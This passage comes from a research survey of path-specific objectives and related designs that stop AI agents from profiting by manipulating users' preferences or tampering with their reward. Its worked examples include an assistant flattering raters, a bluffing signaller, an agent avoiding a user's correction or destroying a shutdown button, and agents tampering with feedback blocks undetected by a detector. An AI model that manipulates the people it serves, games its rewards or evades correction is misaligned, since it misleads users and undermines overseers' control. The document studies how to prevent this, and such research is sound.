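3. For each candidate action, simulate what follows. Let the robust state respond to the action, but set the delicate state to the forecast whenever the simulation needs it, and add up the rewards.
4. Update the policy towards the actions with the highest scores. At the next step, observe the actual state, make a new forecast from there and repeat.

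The forecast must not depend on anything the agent's action can affect. If a platform estimated a user's "original" preferences partly from clicks she made after seeing the recommended post, the agent could influence the estimate, and its incentive to manipulate her would return. In the extreme case, forecasting preferences from the agent's real actions and the real dynamics would be the same as ordinary training. The forecast should also not depend on the policy still being learned, because the usual proofs that training converges would then not apply.

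A forecast that meets the first condition removes the incentive even when it is inaccurate. This is a considerable advantage, since any forecast of someone's preferences will be wrong to some extent. But an inaccurate forecast may lead the agent to serve preferences that the person never had. If the forecast rested on the false assumption that the user in the example was already fond of pandas, the platform would give five panda posts a score of 5 and show them to her. It would have no incentive to make her fond of pandas, but she would still become fond of them if she clicked the first link.

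The designer also needs to know something about the delicate state, though the agent need not. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the agent cannot observe part of this state, the designer can still compute the objective during training if the designer knows the hidden part. That knowledge is easy to get in a simulation but difficult with real people, whose beliefs and preferences are not directly observable.

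### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a small problem in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can take a long path, and the ice cream will have melted by the time it arrives. It can take a short path, but a person is standing in the way. Or it can barge the person into the river, which clears the short path. The delicate state is the person's position:

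| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | Reward 1, task ends | Reward 1, task ends |
| Short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, task ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An agent with an ordinary objective barges the person into the river and takes the short path, for a return of 10. To judge the agents, Farquhar and colleagues also computed an "oracle" return, which subtracts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent's oracle return is 10 − 11 = −1.

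For the path-specific agent, they assumed that the person's position stays as it is. While the person is on the path, the short path scores 0 whether or not the agent barges first, so the agent takes the long path. They also tested a version that takes a random action 10% of the time and so sometimes barges by accident. When this happens, the agent takes the short path at the next opportunity. These are the average returns:

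| Agent | Policy | Ordinary return | Path-specific objective | Return with barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barge, then short path | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Long path, or short path if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for barging would have worked here, but the designer would have had to set it high enough. With a penalty of 8, barging and taking the short path would still earn 2, compared with 1 for the long path. The path-specific agent took the long path without the designer having to specify how bad barging was. This advantage matters more for something like political beliefs, where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

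The payoffs also show that the objective does little to discourage barging. Suppose the agent barges first. Its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path and the agent took the long path next, for a total of 0 + 1 = 1. Taking the long path immediately also scores 1, so the agent is indifferent between the two if there is no penalty for delay. If it happened to barge, it would then find the person in the river and take the short path, exactly like the ordinary agent. Any small penalty for delay would make it prefer to leave the person alone. Its good behaviour depends on this penalty because the objective gives no weight to what happens to the person.

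### Why the agent uses a change it caused by accident

After the random version has barged someone into the river, it faces a new decision, and the person's position is now part of the current state. The designer cuts only the arrows that run into delicate states after the present decision, so the new forecast starts with the person in the river. The short path therefore scores 10, and the agent takes it. The agent had no incentive to cause the accident, because the earlier calculation did not count clearing the way as a benefit of barging.

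Responding to the change is usually better than ignoring it. After an accident, the penalty of 11 applies whatever the agent does next, so the total is −1 if it takes the short path and −10 if it takes the long one. An agent that never used the short path would get a lower oracle return. Farquhar and colleagues argue that designers often want this flexibility, because an agent should respond to the world as it is.

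The case for leaving an effect out of the objective is less clear when the effect works through preferences. Suppose the recommender chose one post at a time and happened to show a panda post first. If the user clicked it and became fond of pandas, four more panda posts would score 4, compared with about 0.94 for four cat posts, and the recommender would show pandas for the rest of the visit. It would be giving her what she now likes, but she likes it because the recommender happened to show her a panda post first. The designer could prevent this by always using the preferences she had when she joined the platform, but the recommender would then also ignore interests she had developed on her own since.

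### When influence is the only way to earn reward

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) applied path-specific training to two small games between a signaller and an opponent. They cut the arrow from the signaller's decision to the opponent's, gave the opponent's decision a distribution that does not depend on the signal, and trained the signaller in the modified game.

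In the war game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It chooses to defend or retreat, and the opponent sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller, so it attacks if it sees a retreat. With ordinary training, a weak signaller learns to bluff by defending, which earns 2 points instead of the 1 for an honest retreat. Once the arrow is cut, its action affects only the single point for suiting its type, so it learns to retreat when weak and no longer deceives the opponent.

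The other game shows a drawback of this approach. The signaller sees a number from 0 to 2, and the opponent, who sees only the signal, bets on what it is. The signaller usually earns points if the bet is right, but in a tenth of rounds it earns more if the opponent makes a particular wrong bet. It can affect its reward only through the opponent's decision. When Sahbane and colleagues left that effect out of the objective, every signal scored the same, so the signaller learned nothing, including how to be honest. They observe that an agent trained this way will also not try to teach, persuade or coordinate with a person.

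Their alternative, shielding, tests each improved policy for deception before the agent adopts it. It found the best honest policy in both games. But it must start from a safe policy, and their version checks every possible situation, which they expect to become impractical in larger problems. They also describe the games as simplistic, with a single step and an opponent whose policy they held fixed.

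A path-specific objective therefore suits tasks in which an agent can earn enough reward without going through the delicate state. A recommender can do this by finding posts that fit people's existing tastes. A tutoring system cannot if its designer treats all of a student's beliefs as delicate, because its purpose is to change some of them. The designer would have to let the system influence, for example, the student's knowledge of algebra while protecting her political opinions, and represent the two as separate variables in the causal model.

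## Other designs that score an agent by a judgment it could not affect

Researchers had proposed several designs of this kind before Farquhar and colleagues named path-specific objectives. Most aimed to stop an agent from tampering with the source of its reward, which may be a program, a person, or a program that learns from a person. Farquhar and colleagues present these designs as special cases of their method. We can test this claim by applying each design to the same example.

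Suppose developers train a writing assistant on a rater's scores. It can answer a question plainly or add compliments. In a neutral mood, the rater would give the plain answer 6 out of 10 and the flattering one 4, because the compliments take up space. But she reads the answer before she scores it, and compliments change her mood. We will consider two versions of her after she is flattered, a generous rater who adds 3 points to everything and a vain rater who develops a liking for compliments.

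| | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Either rater, neutral | 6 | 4 |
| Generous rater, flattered | 9 | 7 |
| Vain rater, flattered | 7 | 9 |

With ordinary training, both raters give a plain answer 6. The generous rater gives a flattering answer 7 and the vain rater gives it 9, so the assistant learns to flatter both. A path-specific objective with plain answers as the default scores every answer as a neutral rater would, so the assistant answers plainly.

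### Paying only when a random check takes place

Armstrong began work on "indifference" methods, also called value indifference, in 2010 under the name utility indifference. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, explain them with a robot at a concert. At the door it gives wristbands to people it judges to be adults, and later it serves drinks. It loses a point each time it asks to see someone's ID and each time a human check shows that it got a wristband wrong, but humans check only 1% of people. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each it serves to someone without one. Half the visitors are adults, and two thirds of people look the age they are. The robot earns about 0.5 points per visitor if it gives wristbands to those who look adult, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone.

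One remedy rewards the robot for drinks only when a human has checked the customer's ID, with a point for serving an adult and a penalty for serving a teenager. The robot can't influence who gets checked, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if its probability, given what has happened so far, is the same whatever the agent does next. They prove that an agent whose reward is constant whenever an unriggable event occurs will act as if that event were impossible. Here the event is a customer going unchecked, so the robot behaves as if a human checked everybody.

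For the writing assistant, a lottery could send 1% of answers to a panel that the compliments do not affect, and the developers could train on the panel's scores alone. The assistant would not know which answers the panel would see, so it would answer every question plainly. But if the lottery only selected 1% of the original rater's scores for training, a flattering answer would still score 7 and a plain one 6. The lottery stops the assistant from influencing whether an answer is checked, but the developers must separately protect the person who checks it from influence.

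A second remedy is a corrective reward. When an agent's reward function changes, the agent receives a one-off reward equal to the reward it could have expected under the old function minus the reward it expects under the new one. Suppose a compliment now would raise the generous rater's score for the next plain answer from 6 to 9. The correction is 6 − 9 = −3, which cancels the gain. Afterwards the assistant aims for the new scores. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this arrangement is unstable, because an agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction.

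### Ignoring one channel

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's that is closer to a path-specific objective. An action *A* affects an outcome *C*, partly through a channel *B* that the agent should ignore. The value of a candidate policy *d′*, given that the agent's policy is *d*, is

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

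The channel takes the value that the agent's own policy produces, and everything else responds to the candidate policy. A policy is optimal if no candidate beats it on this measure. Such a policy always exists, although it may have to choose at random.

For the generous rater, the only solution is to answer plainly, since plain answers score 2 points more than compliments in either mood. For the vain rater, there are two solutions. Plain answers are one, because they leave her neutral, and in that mood they score 6 and compliments score 4. Constant flattery is the other, because it keeps her flattered, and in that mood compliments score 9 and plain answers score 7. The assistant gains nothing from changing her mood, but if it already flatters her, it has no reason to stop.

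Taylor illustrates the definition with a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the agent earns a point per paperclip. If somebody does, it earns 10 for shutting down immediately, 5 for pressing the button itself before shutting down, and nothing for making paperclips. Making ten paperclips causes a person to press the button, but the agent can instead destroy the button and make nine. The only solution is to shut down immediately half the time and make ten paperclips the other half. The agent values this policy at 5 points, but it always earns 0, because nobody presses the button when the agent shuts down and somebody always does when it makes ten paperclips. Ignoring a channel removes the incentive to interfere with it, but the agent can lose all its reward through effects it ignores.

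### Freezing the judge

Carey and colleagues proposed a recommender that uses a frozen preference model to predict clicks from a user's original opinions. For the writing assistant, the developers would fit a model to the rater's scores, stop updating it, and use its predictions as the reward. The assistant could then no longer affect its reward by changing the rater's mood.

However, if the rater gave those scores after reading compliments, the model has learned to score flattering answers 7 and plain ones 6, and freezing it preserves this error. Training it on data from people who had each seen only one item, as Carey and colleagues suggested for posts, would not help, because a single flattering answer is enough to change the rater's mood. The developers need scores from people who can judge a flattering answer without being flattered by it, such as readers who know that the compliments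 are for someone else.

Another design lets the judge change but has the agent plan with the judge's current standards. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. At each step, the agent simulates possible futures and evaluates them all with the reward function it has now.

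They show that the result depends on how the agent expects to behave later. In their example, an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward function wrongly favours rocks, but a user will correct it if the agent visits her. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1. An ordinary agent makes both rewards positive and collects both. An agent that plans with its current reward function but foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if it would always keep its current function has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles. It accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

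If the assistant plans in the last of these ways, it answers a neutral rater plainly but adopts her new standards as soon as they change. If it flatters the vain rater by accident, she starts to prefer compliments, and it goes on flattering her for as long as that keeps her in the same mood. If the assistant instead foresees its later behaviour, it has an incentive to keep her standards as they are. It will then avoid flattering her, but it will also gain by keeping her away from a colleague who might teach her to mark more strictly.

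Both results assume that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects nothing except the agent. A rater's mood is not private, because it can also affect how many questions she asks. Suppose she asks one question when neutral and two when flattered. The assistant could flatter her in its first answer and answer the second question plainly, which would earn 4 + 6 = 10 points by her neutral standards, while a single plain answer would earn 6. The assistant would gain by flattering her even though her standards for scoring were fixed. A path-specific objective avoids this if the designer treats her mood as delicate, because her mood then stays neutral throughout the simulation and she asks only one question.

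### Rewards that no action can influence

A designer can also score an agent by the standards the judge would have had if the agent had followed a safe policy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call the result a counterfactual reward function. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version for the concert robot, the reward for a drink depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The safe policy can be a poor way to do the job, as long as it produces trustworthy standards. Checking everyone's ID averages −1 point per visitor under the original reward, but it shows who is an adult.

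The assistant's safe policy could be to answer plainly. Flattering either rater then gains it nothing, even after an accident, because it always uses the standards the rater would have had without compliments. But the assistant may also ignore corrections. If a rater learned something in the actual conversation that made her stricter, the assistant would disregard it, because she would not have learned it under the safe policy.

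Scoring an agent by a judgment it could not affect is one way to achieve what Armstrong, Leike and colleagues called "uninfluenceable" learning in 2020, where the agent learns its reward function from facts that its actions cannot change. This requirement is stronger than being unriggable. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a rater marks strictly or leniently, and the agent can swap beforehand which side of the coin leads to which standard. The chance of strict marking is one half either way, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can still affect which standard the rater uses.

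Another design has the assistant treat the rater's scores purely as evidence of what she values. If the assistant knows that compliments add 3 points to the generous rater's scores, it will read a 7 for a flattering answer as a 4. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that the assistant cannot learn how compliments affect the scores from the scores themselves, because it never observes her true values. The designer has to specify the effect. If the designer assumes that the rater's mood does not affect her scores, the assistant will conclude that she values compliments.

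Uninfluenceable learning also leaves the agent with an incentive to gather information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn her preferences sooner.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, took a different approach, which does not require a forecast of the judge's state. The supervisor scores how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences, and the agent chooses each action for its immediate approval. Decoupled approval adds a second draw from the policy:

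1. In state *s*, draw two actions independently from the current policy: *a* to carry out and *k* to ask about.
2. Carry out *a*, which may corrupt the feedback.
3. Receive the supervisor's score for *k*, including any corruption, as $\tilde d$.
4. Update the policy's parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

If *k* always equaled *a*, this would be ordinary training on approval. Drawing them separately removes the gain from tampering when the corruption adds the same amount to the score of every possible query. The corruption's contribution to the average update is then the average corruption multiplied by the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, and the second average is always zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to one.

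The generous rater fits this assumption if she can judge the answer in the query without being flattered by it. Suppose the assistant actually gives a flattering answer with probability *p*. Queries about plain answers then average 6 + 3*p* points, and queries about flattering ones average 4 + 3*p*. The plain answer scores 2 points higher whatever *p* is, so the assistant learns to answer plainly.

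For the vain rater, the average scores are 6 + *p* for plain answers and 4 + 5*p* for flattery. Plain answers score higher only while *p* is below one half, so an assistant that starts out flattering less than half the time learns to stop, and one that starts above half learns to always flatter. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise the scores of queries about themselves "self-aggrandizing", and suspect that their method can still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions.

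Written answers are also harder because a rater has to read an answer to judge it, whereas a supervisor can judge a proposal to move a block before any block moves. If the answer she is asked to rate flatters her, separating it from the answer the assistant actually gives does not stop the flattery from influencing her rating.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The feedback passes through pairs of blocks, with the distance between the blocks representing the score, so an agent can change its feedback by pushing them. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode. Policy gradients and Q-learning are two standard training algorithms:

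| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training with feedback that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

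The agent with secure feedback had nothing to gain by disturbing the blocks, but even it did so in 6% of episodes. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval, and decoupling reduced tampering further. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

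These results are averages of two training runs, and the "supervisor" was a neural network trained on the true rewards. The experiment shows that decoupling works with large networks, even in an environment where the assumption about corruption does not strictly hold. It did not include a judge whose preferences could change.

Uesato and colleagues also found a failure that a causal graph of one decision would not reveal. In a tiny problem with two actions, decoupled Q-learning often learned to tamper unless they corrected for how often the agent queried each action. The agent draws both the action it takes and the action it queries from the same policy, which changes during training. When that policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and queries tampering more, so queries about tampering tend to coincide with inflated scores. The algorithm favoured the right action on more than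 80% of steps in 98 out of 100 runs with the correction, compared with 15 out of 100 without it.

### Planning in an edited model

Koen Holtman's counterfactual planning is a general way to build such agents for sequences of decisions. The designer writes a causal model of the real world and a second model, the "planning world", that deliberately differs from it. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and carries it out in the real one. In one of Holtman's designs, people can change the agent's reward function through an input terminal. In the planning world, however, the reward depends only on the terminal's earlier signal, so the agent gains nothing by controlling later signals.

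The writing assistant's planning world would contain no arrow from its answers to the rater's mood, so it would answer both raters plainly. Holtman prefers to say that such an edit "suppresses" an incentive, because the agent may have other incentives through paths the designer left in. For example, if flattery also made the rater recommend the assistant to friends, and the designer had drawn this as a separate arrow, the assistant could still have an incentive to flatter.

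| Design | What supplies the judgment | Does flattery still pay? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random check | A neutral panel, on 1% of answers | No | Little data; the panel must stay neutral |
| Corrective reward | The old standards, when the standards change | Not by causing the change | The agent serves the new standards afterwards |
| Ignoring a channel | The mood that the agent's own policy produces | Not with the generous rater; with the vain rater it can sustain itself | The agent may lose reward through the ignored channel |
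| Frozen preference model | Scores from before training | Only if flattery affected those scores | Real changes of mind have no effect |
| Current reward function | The rater's present standards | After an accidental change, it can | Gains through other effects of her mood |
| Counterfactual reward function | Her standards under a safe policy | Not through her standards | An incentive to seek information; some corrections have no effect |
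| Learning her values directly | An inference from her scores | Not if the designer models flattery correctly | An incentive to seek information |
| Decoupled approval | Her score for a separately drawn answer | Not with the generous rater; with the vain rater only if flattery is common at first | The query itself may flatter her |
| Counterfactual planning | A model without the path through her mood | Not through that path | Gains through paths left in the model |

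### How far these are one objective

Farquhar and colleagues are right that each of these designs scores an action using a judgment that the action did not produce. Their framework best fits the frozen preference model, which corresponds to a path-specific objective in which the delicate state stays at its initial value. They describe current-reward-function optimisation in the same way, and they describe counterfactual reward functions as a forecast under a default policy. In both cases they note the extra assumption that the delicate state does not directly affect the rest of the world. If a designer applies these methods to people without checking this assumption, the agent can still be rewarded for flattery, as the example of the rater who asks more questions shows.

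Decoupled approval fits less closely. Farquhar and colleagues classify it as a forecast whose default policy is the agent's current policy, but with a separate random draw. This breaks their rule that the forecast should not depend on the policy being learned. Uesato and colleagues had to prove convergence separately, under their assumption about corruption. The difference matters for the vain rater because a default of plain answers would always favour plain answers, while decoupled approval can settle on flattery.

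Taylor's proposal has the same dependence on the agent's own policy, and it also differs from a path-specific objective in how it treats chance. A comment on Taylor's post describes an agent that sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody presses a button if and only if the coin landed heads. Paperclips are valuable if the button is pressed and staples if it is not, with paperclips worth slightly more. Under a version of Taylor's rule for policies that respond to what they observe, the agent always makes paperclips, because the rule samples the button's state independently of the coin. A path-specific objective uses the same noise in both passes, so the coin still determines the button, and the agent makes staples when it sees tails.

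Another commenter replied that the rule is meant to ignore the coin, since the coin matters only through the button. But an assistant that followed this rule would also ignore signs that a rater's mood had changed for her own reasons. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes making the channel artificially independent of the action, which requires the designer to supply a distribution over actions. That brings Taylor's idea closer to a path-specific objective, and the designer again has to choose a baseline.

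## Penalising changes in people's preferences

An agent with a path-specific objective gains nothing by changing people's preferences, but it may change them anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that designers should not ignore these changes. Every recommender influences its users, so a company that chooses a recommender also chooses how its users will change. Carroll and colleagues want the company to estimate those changes before deploying the system, and to train the system to avoid the changes the company has no reason to trust.

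### The case for measuring influence

Engagement figures do not show this kind of harm. A recommender that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still appear to perform well as long as she kept clicking. Removing the system's incentive to change preferences may not prevent the harm. Carroll and colleagues discuss two ways to remove the incentive, path-specific objectives and myopic training, in which the system picks each set of items only for its immediate payoff. They object that such systems can still influence users in systematically undesirable ways. For example, a system that predicts tastes accurately will show people more of what they already like. If people grow fonder of whatever they see, their tastes will narrow even though the system has no incentive to narrow them.

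Some evidence suggests that platforms change people. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), listeners rated songs after seeing a cue from a recommender. The cues changed how much they liked the songs, and a "dislike" cue lowered ratings more when listeners trusted the system more. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites two larger experiments. In one, researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users, which changed the emotions those users expressed. In the other, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarised and reported greater well-being, but followed the news less. These experiments show that feeds affect people, but they don't show that a recommender with no incentive to change people would do much harm.

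A designer who assumes that preferences are fixed may also choose the wrong system. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender that never suggests harmful content, though users can find it elsewhere. In this model, the best recommendations differ drastically depending on whether users' preferences are fixed or change.

### Learning how preferences change

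Earlier researchers had mostly written down by hand how simulated users change. Carroll and colleagues instead learn it from the records that a platform already keeps, which list the items each user saw (a "slate") and the one she chose:

1. Collect these records from earlier recommenders, preferably varied ones.
2. Assume a choice model, which gives the probability that a user with certain preferences picks each item on a slate.
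3. Train a neural network to read a user's history and estimate her next preferences. The choice model converts the estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training improves the match with what she actually chose.
4. To try out a new recommender, draw a slate from it, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat. Many such runs show what preferences the new recommender would probably produce.

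The network's data don't include people's preferences, so the method depends on an assumed model of how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues consider some assumption of this kind almost unavoidable. Even with it, different preferences can sometimes explain the same choices.

Their model represents a user's preferences and an item as lists of numbers, $u$ and $x$. The item's value to her is the product $x^\top u$, and she picks it with probability proportional to $e^{\beta x^\top u}$ times its share of the slate. The number β measures how predictable she is. If two equally common items are worth 1 and 0 to her, she picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 4. A recommender can therefore earn more by moving people towards preferences that make them predictable.

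Earlier recommenders have already influenced existing users, so a second network estimates these users' initial preferences from their later choices, and a third predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. This resembles the calculation about Ana, but it is less accurate because it recovers only a user's initial preferences, and not everything else about her that affects how she responds.

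### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues list "safe shifts", preference changes that they have some reason to trust, and treat large departures from them as suspect. This avoids having to define a bad shift. In one safe shift, users keep their initial preferences. The other, which they call the natural shift, is the change that would occur if a recommender picked items at random. They use it to approximate having no recommender, although random posts may not be a fair baseline.

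They measure the distance between a user's actual and safe preferences by how differently the two value the items she picks:

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item she picks at step *t* under recommender π, and $u_t^{\pi}$ represents her preferences at that step. The distance is large when she enjoys what she picks but would not have enjoyed it with her safe preferences.

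Suppose a user values a gardening video at 3 and a political one at 1. The recommender can leave her tastes alone or first show her posts that change these values to 1 and 4. It then offers her one video of each kind, and she watches the one she values more. If her tastes are unchanged, she watches the gardening video, so engagement is 3 and the distance is 0. If they have changed, she watches the political video, and engagement is 4. Under her initial preferences, she valued that video at 1, so the distance is 4 − 1 = 3.

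An ordinary agent changes her tastes because doing so scores 4 and leaving them alone scores 3. If the designer subtracts the distance multiplied by a weight ν, changing them scores 4 − 3ν and leaving them alone still scores 3, so the penalty works only if ν is greater than 1/3. The designer has to decide how much engagement is worth giving up to avoid a change, but not whether politics is worse than gardening.

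The full objective subtracts both distances, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. Each distance contains the engagement term itself, so we can collect terms and write the objective as

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1 (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_0 + \nu_2 (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

where $u_0$ is the user's initial preferences and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ the preferences she would have had under the random recommender. The penalised agent thus maximises a weighted average of three valuations of the same items. Carroll and colleagues give the three equal weight in their experiments, which corresponds to $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$. They describe this as hedging their bets about the value of a preference shift.

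### The simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because testing it requires knowing people's true preferences. Each user's preferences are a point on a circle, and an item's value to the user depends on the angle between the item and that point. Users start at around 130°. Their predictability, β, peaks near 80°, where it is 1, and near 270°, where it is 4. At each step they tend to adopt preferences that suit the items they expect to see, while giving most weight to their current tastes. With random recommendations, most drift towards 80°, but a recommender can get more engagement by moving them to 270°.

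The records for training the user models consisted of 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, of which 7,500 were for training and 2,500 for validation. The researchers first trained and scored recommenders with exact knowledge of how the users change, which they call oracle access. These are the total values of the items users picked, averaged over 1,000 trajectories:

| Preferences that value the items | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
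|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning, which plans for long-term engagement, achieved the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. With the penalty, that value rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but many companies would consider it large.

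The myopic recommender supports their argument that removing an incentive is not enough. It ignored the later effects of its choices but still shifted users' preferences in the same direction as reinforcement learning did, though much less. This is only indirect evidence about path-specific objectives, because an agent with such an objective can plan ahead using forecast preferences.

Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised agent to maximise this sum, so its higher score shows that the training worked but not that the sum measures what is good for people.

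A real platform would have only the learned user models. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on these models, the results with the true users were similar. The penalised system scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 under the three valuations, and the unpenalised one scored 6.40, −1.24 and −1.83. Estimates from the learned models also ranked the two systems correctly, but they made the unpenalised one look much safer than it was. Its estimated sum was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, and the estimated value of its items under random-recommender preferences was +1.48, when the true value was −1.83. A company could use such estimates to choose the better of two recommenders, but approving a recommender because its estimated score was above some threshold would be risky.

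The test was also favourable to the method in several ways. Half of the training records came from a policy that acted like the random recommender 80% of the time, so the network's training data included behaviour close to the baseline it later had to predict. Carroll and colleagues designed the environment so that reinforcement learning would manipulate users, and they warn that not every real setting has this property. They also expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, which may take far more data to learn. Their estimates held up when the assumed choice model was somewhat wrong, but worsened as the error grew. Their "preferences" are whatever explains a person's immediate choices, which may differ from what she wants in the long run.

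### What a penalty gives the agent a reason to do

In 2023, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward and colleagues raised two objections to penalties of this kind, which they classify as impact measures. An impact measure penalises an agent for how much the world, or a person, differs from how it would have been under a baseline.

Their first objection is that the agent still has an instrumental control incentive over people's preferences. The penalty depends on those preferences, so they lie on a directed path from the agent's decision to its reward. In the gardening example with ν = 0.5, the best policy leaves the user's tastes unchanged and scores 3. With the tastes she would have had after the political posts, the score would be 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and because this differs from 3, the agent has the incentive.

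The second objection is that, because this incentive favours leaving the user as she was, the agent may work against new interests, as with the user whose friend introduced her to pandas. Suppose a friend gets the gardening fan interested in politics, so that she now values gardening at 1 and politics at 4. The recommender scores 2.5 by accepting the change and 3 by drawing her back to gardening. An agent with a path-specific objective that starts from her present tastes scores 4 either way.

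The strength of this objection depends on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that tries to keep preferences static, which they would expect from relying only on the distance from initial preferences. A perfect forecast of her tastes under a random recommender would include the friend's influence, because the friend would have talked to her anyway. The agent would then gain nothing by winning her back. But the platform's records do not include the conversation, so a model trained on them would have to attribute her new interest to the feed or to her initial tastes. If it attributed the interest to the feed, the agent could be penalised for the friend's influence.

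Even with a perfect forecast, the method would penalise interests that people develop only through good recommendations. If a well-chosen video introduces someone to pottery, and random videos would almost never have done so, her new hobby counts as a departure from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless systems.

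A designer could limit influence instead of penalising it. Kanwal and Tran, who regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, propose restricting how much a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. The designer then doesn't need to weigh each change against engagement, but must still choose the limit. In the gardening example, a maximum distance of 2 would stop the recommender from changing the user's tastes. A maximum of 3 would permit the change, and the recommender would make it because it would gain a point of engagement without a penalty.

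### A penalty that is partly a path-specific objective

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) gives the paper by Carroll and colleagues as an example of both impact measures and path-specific objectives. Their objective resembles a path-specific one because two of the three terms in its rewritten form above value items by preferences that the recommender did not influence. If the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ add up to one, the term for current preferences disappears and only the other two remain.

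But the user still picks the items being valued, and she picks them with her influenced preferences. In the gardening example with ν = 1, only her initial preferences determine the value of an item. She picks gardening, which is worth 3, if the recommender leaves her tastes alone, and politics, which is worth 1, if it changes them. The recommender therefore has an incentive to keep her tastes as they were, even though her current preferences have no weight in valuing the items. A path-specific objective would also use her initial tastes to simulate the choice. She would then pick gardening in the simulation, so the recommender would score 3 whether or not it had changed her tastes.

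The difference would disappear if the recommender always showed a single kind of item, because the user's preferences would then no longer affect what she picked. But in the simulation, the recommender could only choose among six broad mixtures of items, so users' influenced preferences always had some effect on its score. Carroll and colleagues could remove this path by also drawing the user's choices from the safe preferences. That would remove the recommender's incentive to keep people's preferences from changing, but also its reason to avoid changing them itself.

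### Evidence that would decide between them

Much of the disagreement is about how people respond to a system that has no incentive to change them. Path-specific objectives make a system safe only if people's preferences are stable, meaning that the agent's unintended influence is unlikely to harm those preferences. Farquhar and colleagues call stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree", and in their simulated recommender the method slowed preference drift but did not stop it. Ward and colleagues concede that the method does not help with echo chambers, and that adding an impact measure would bring back some of the bad incentives.

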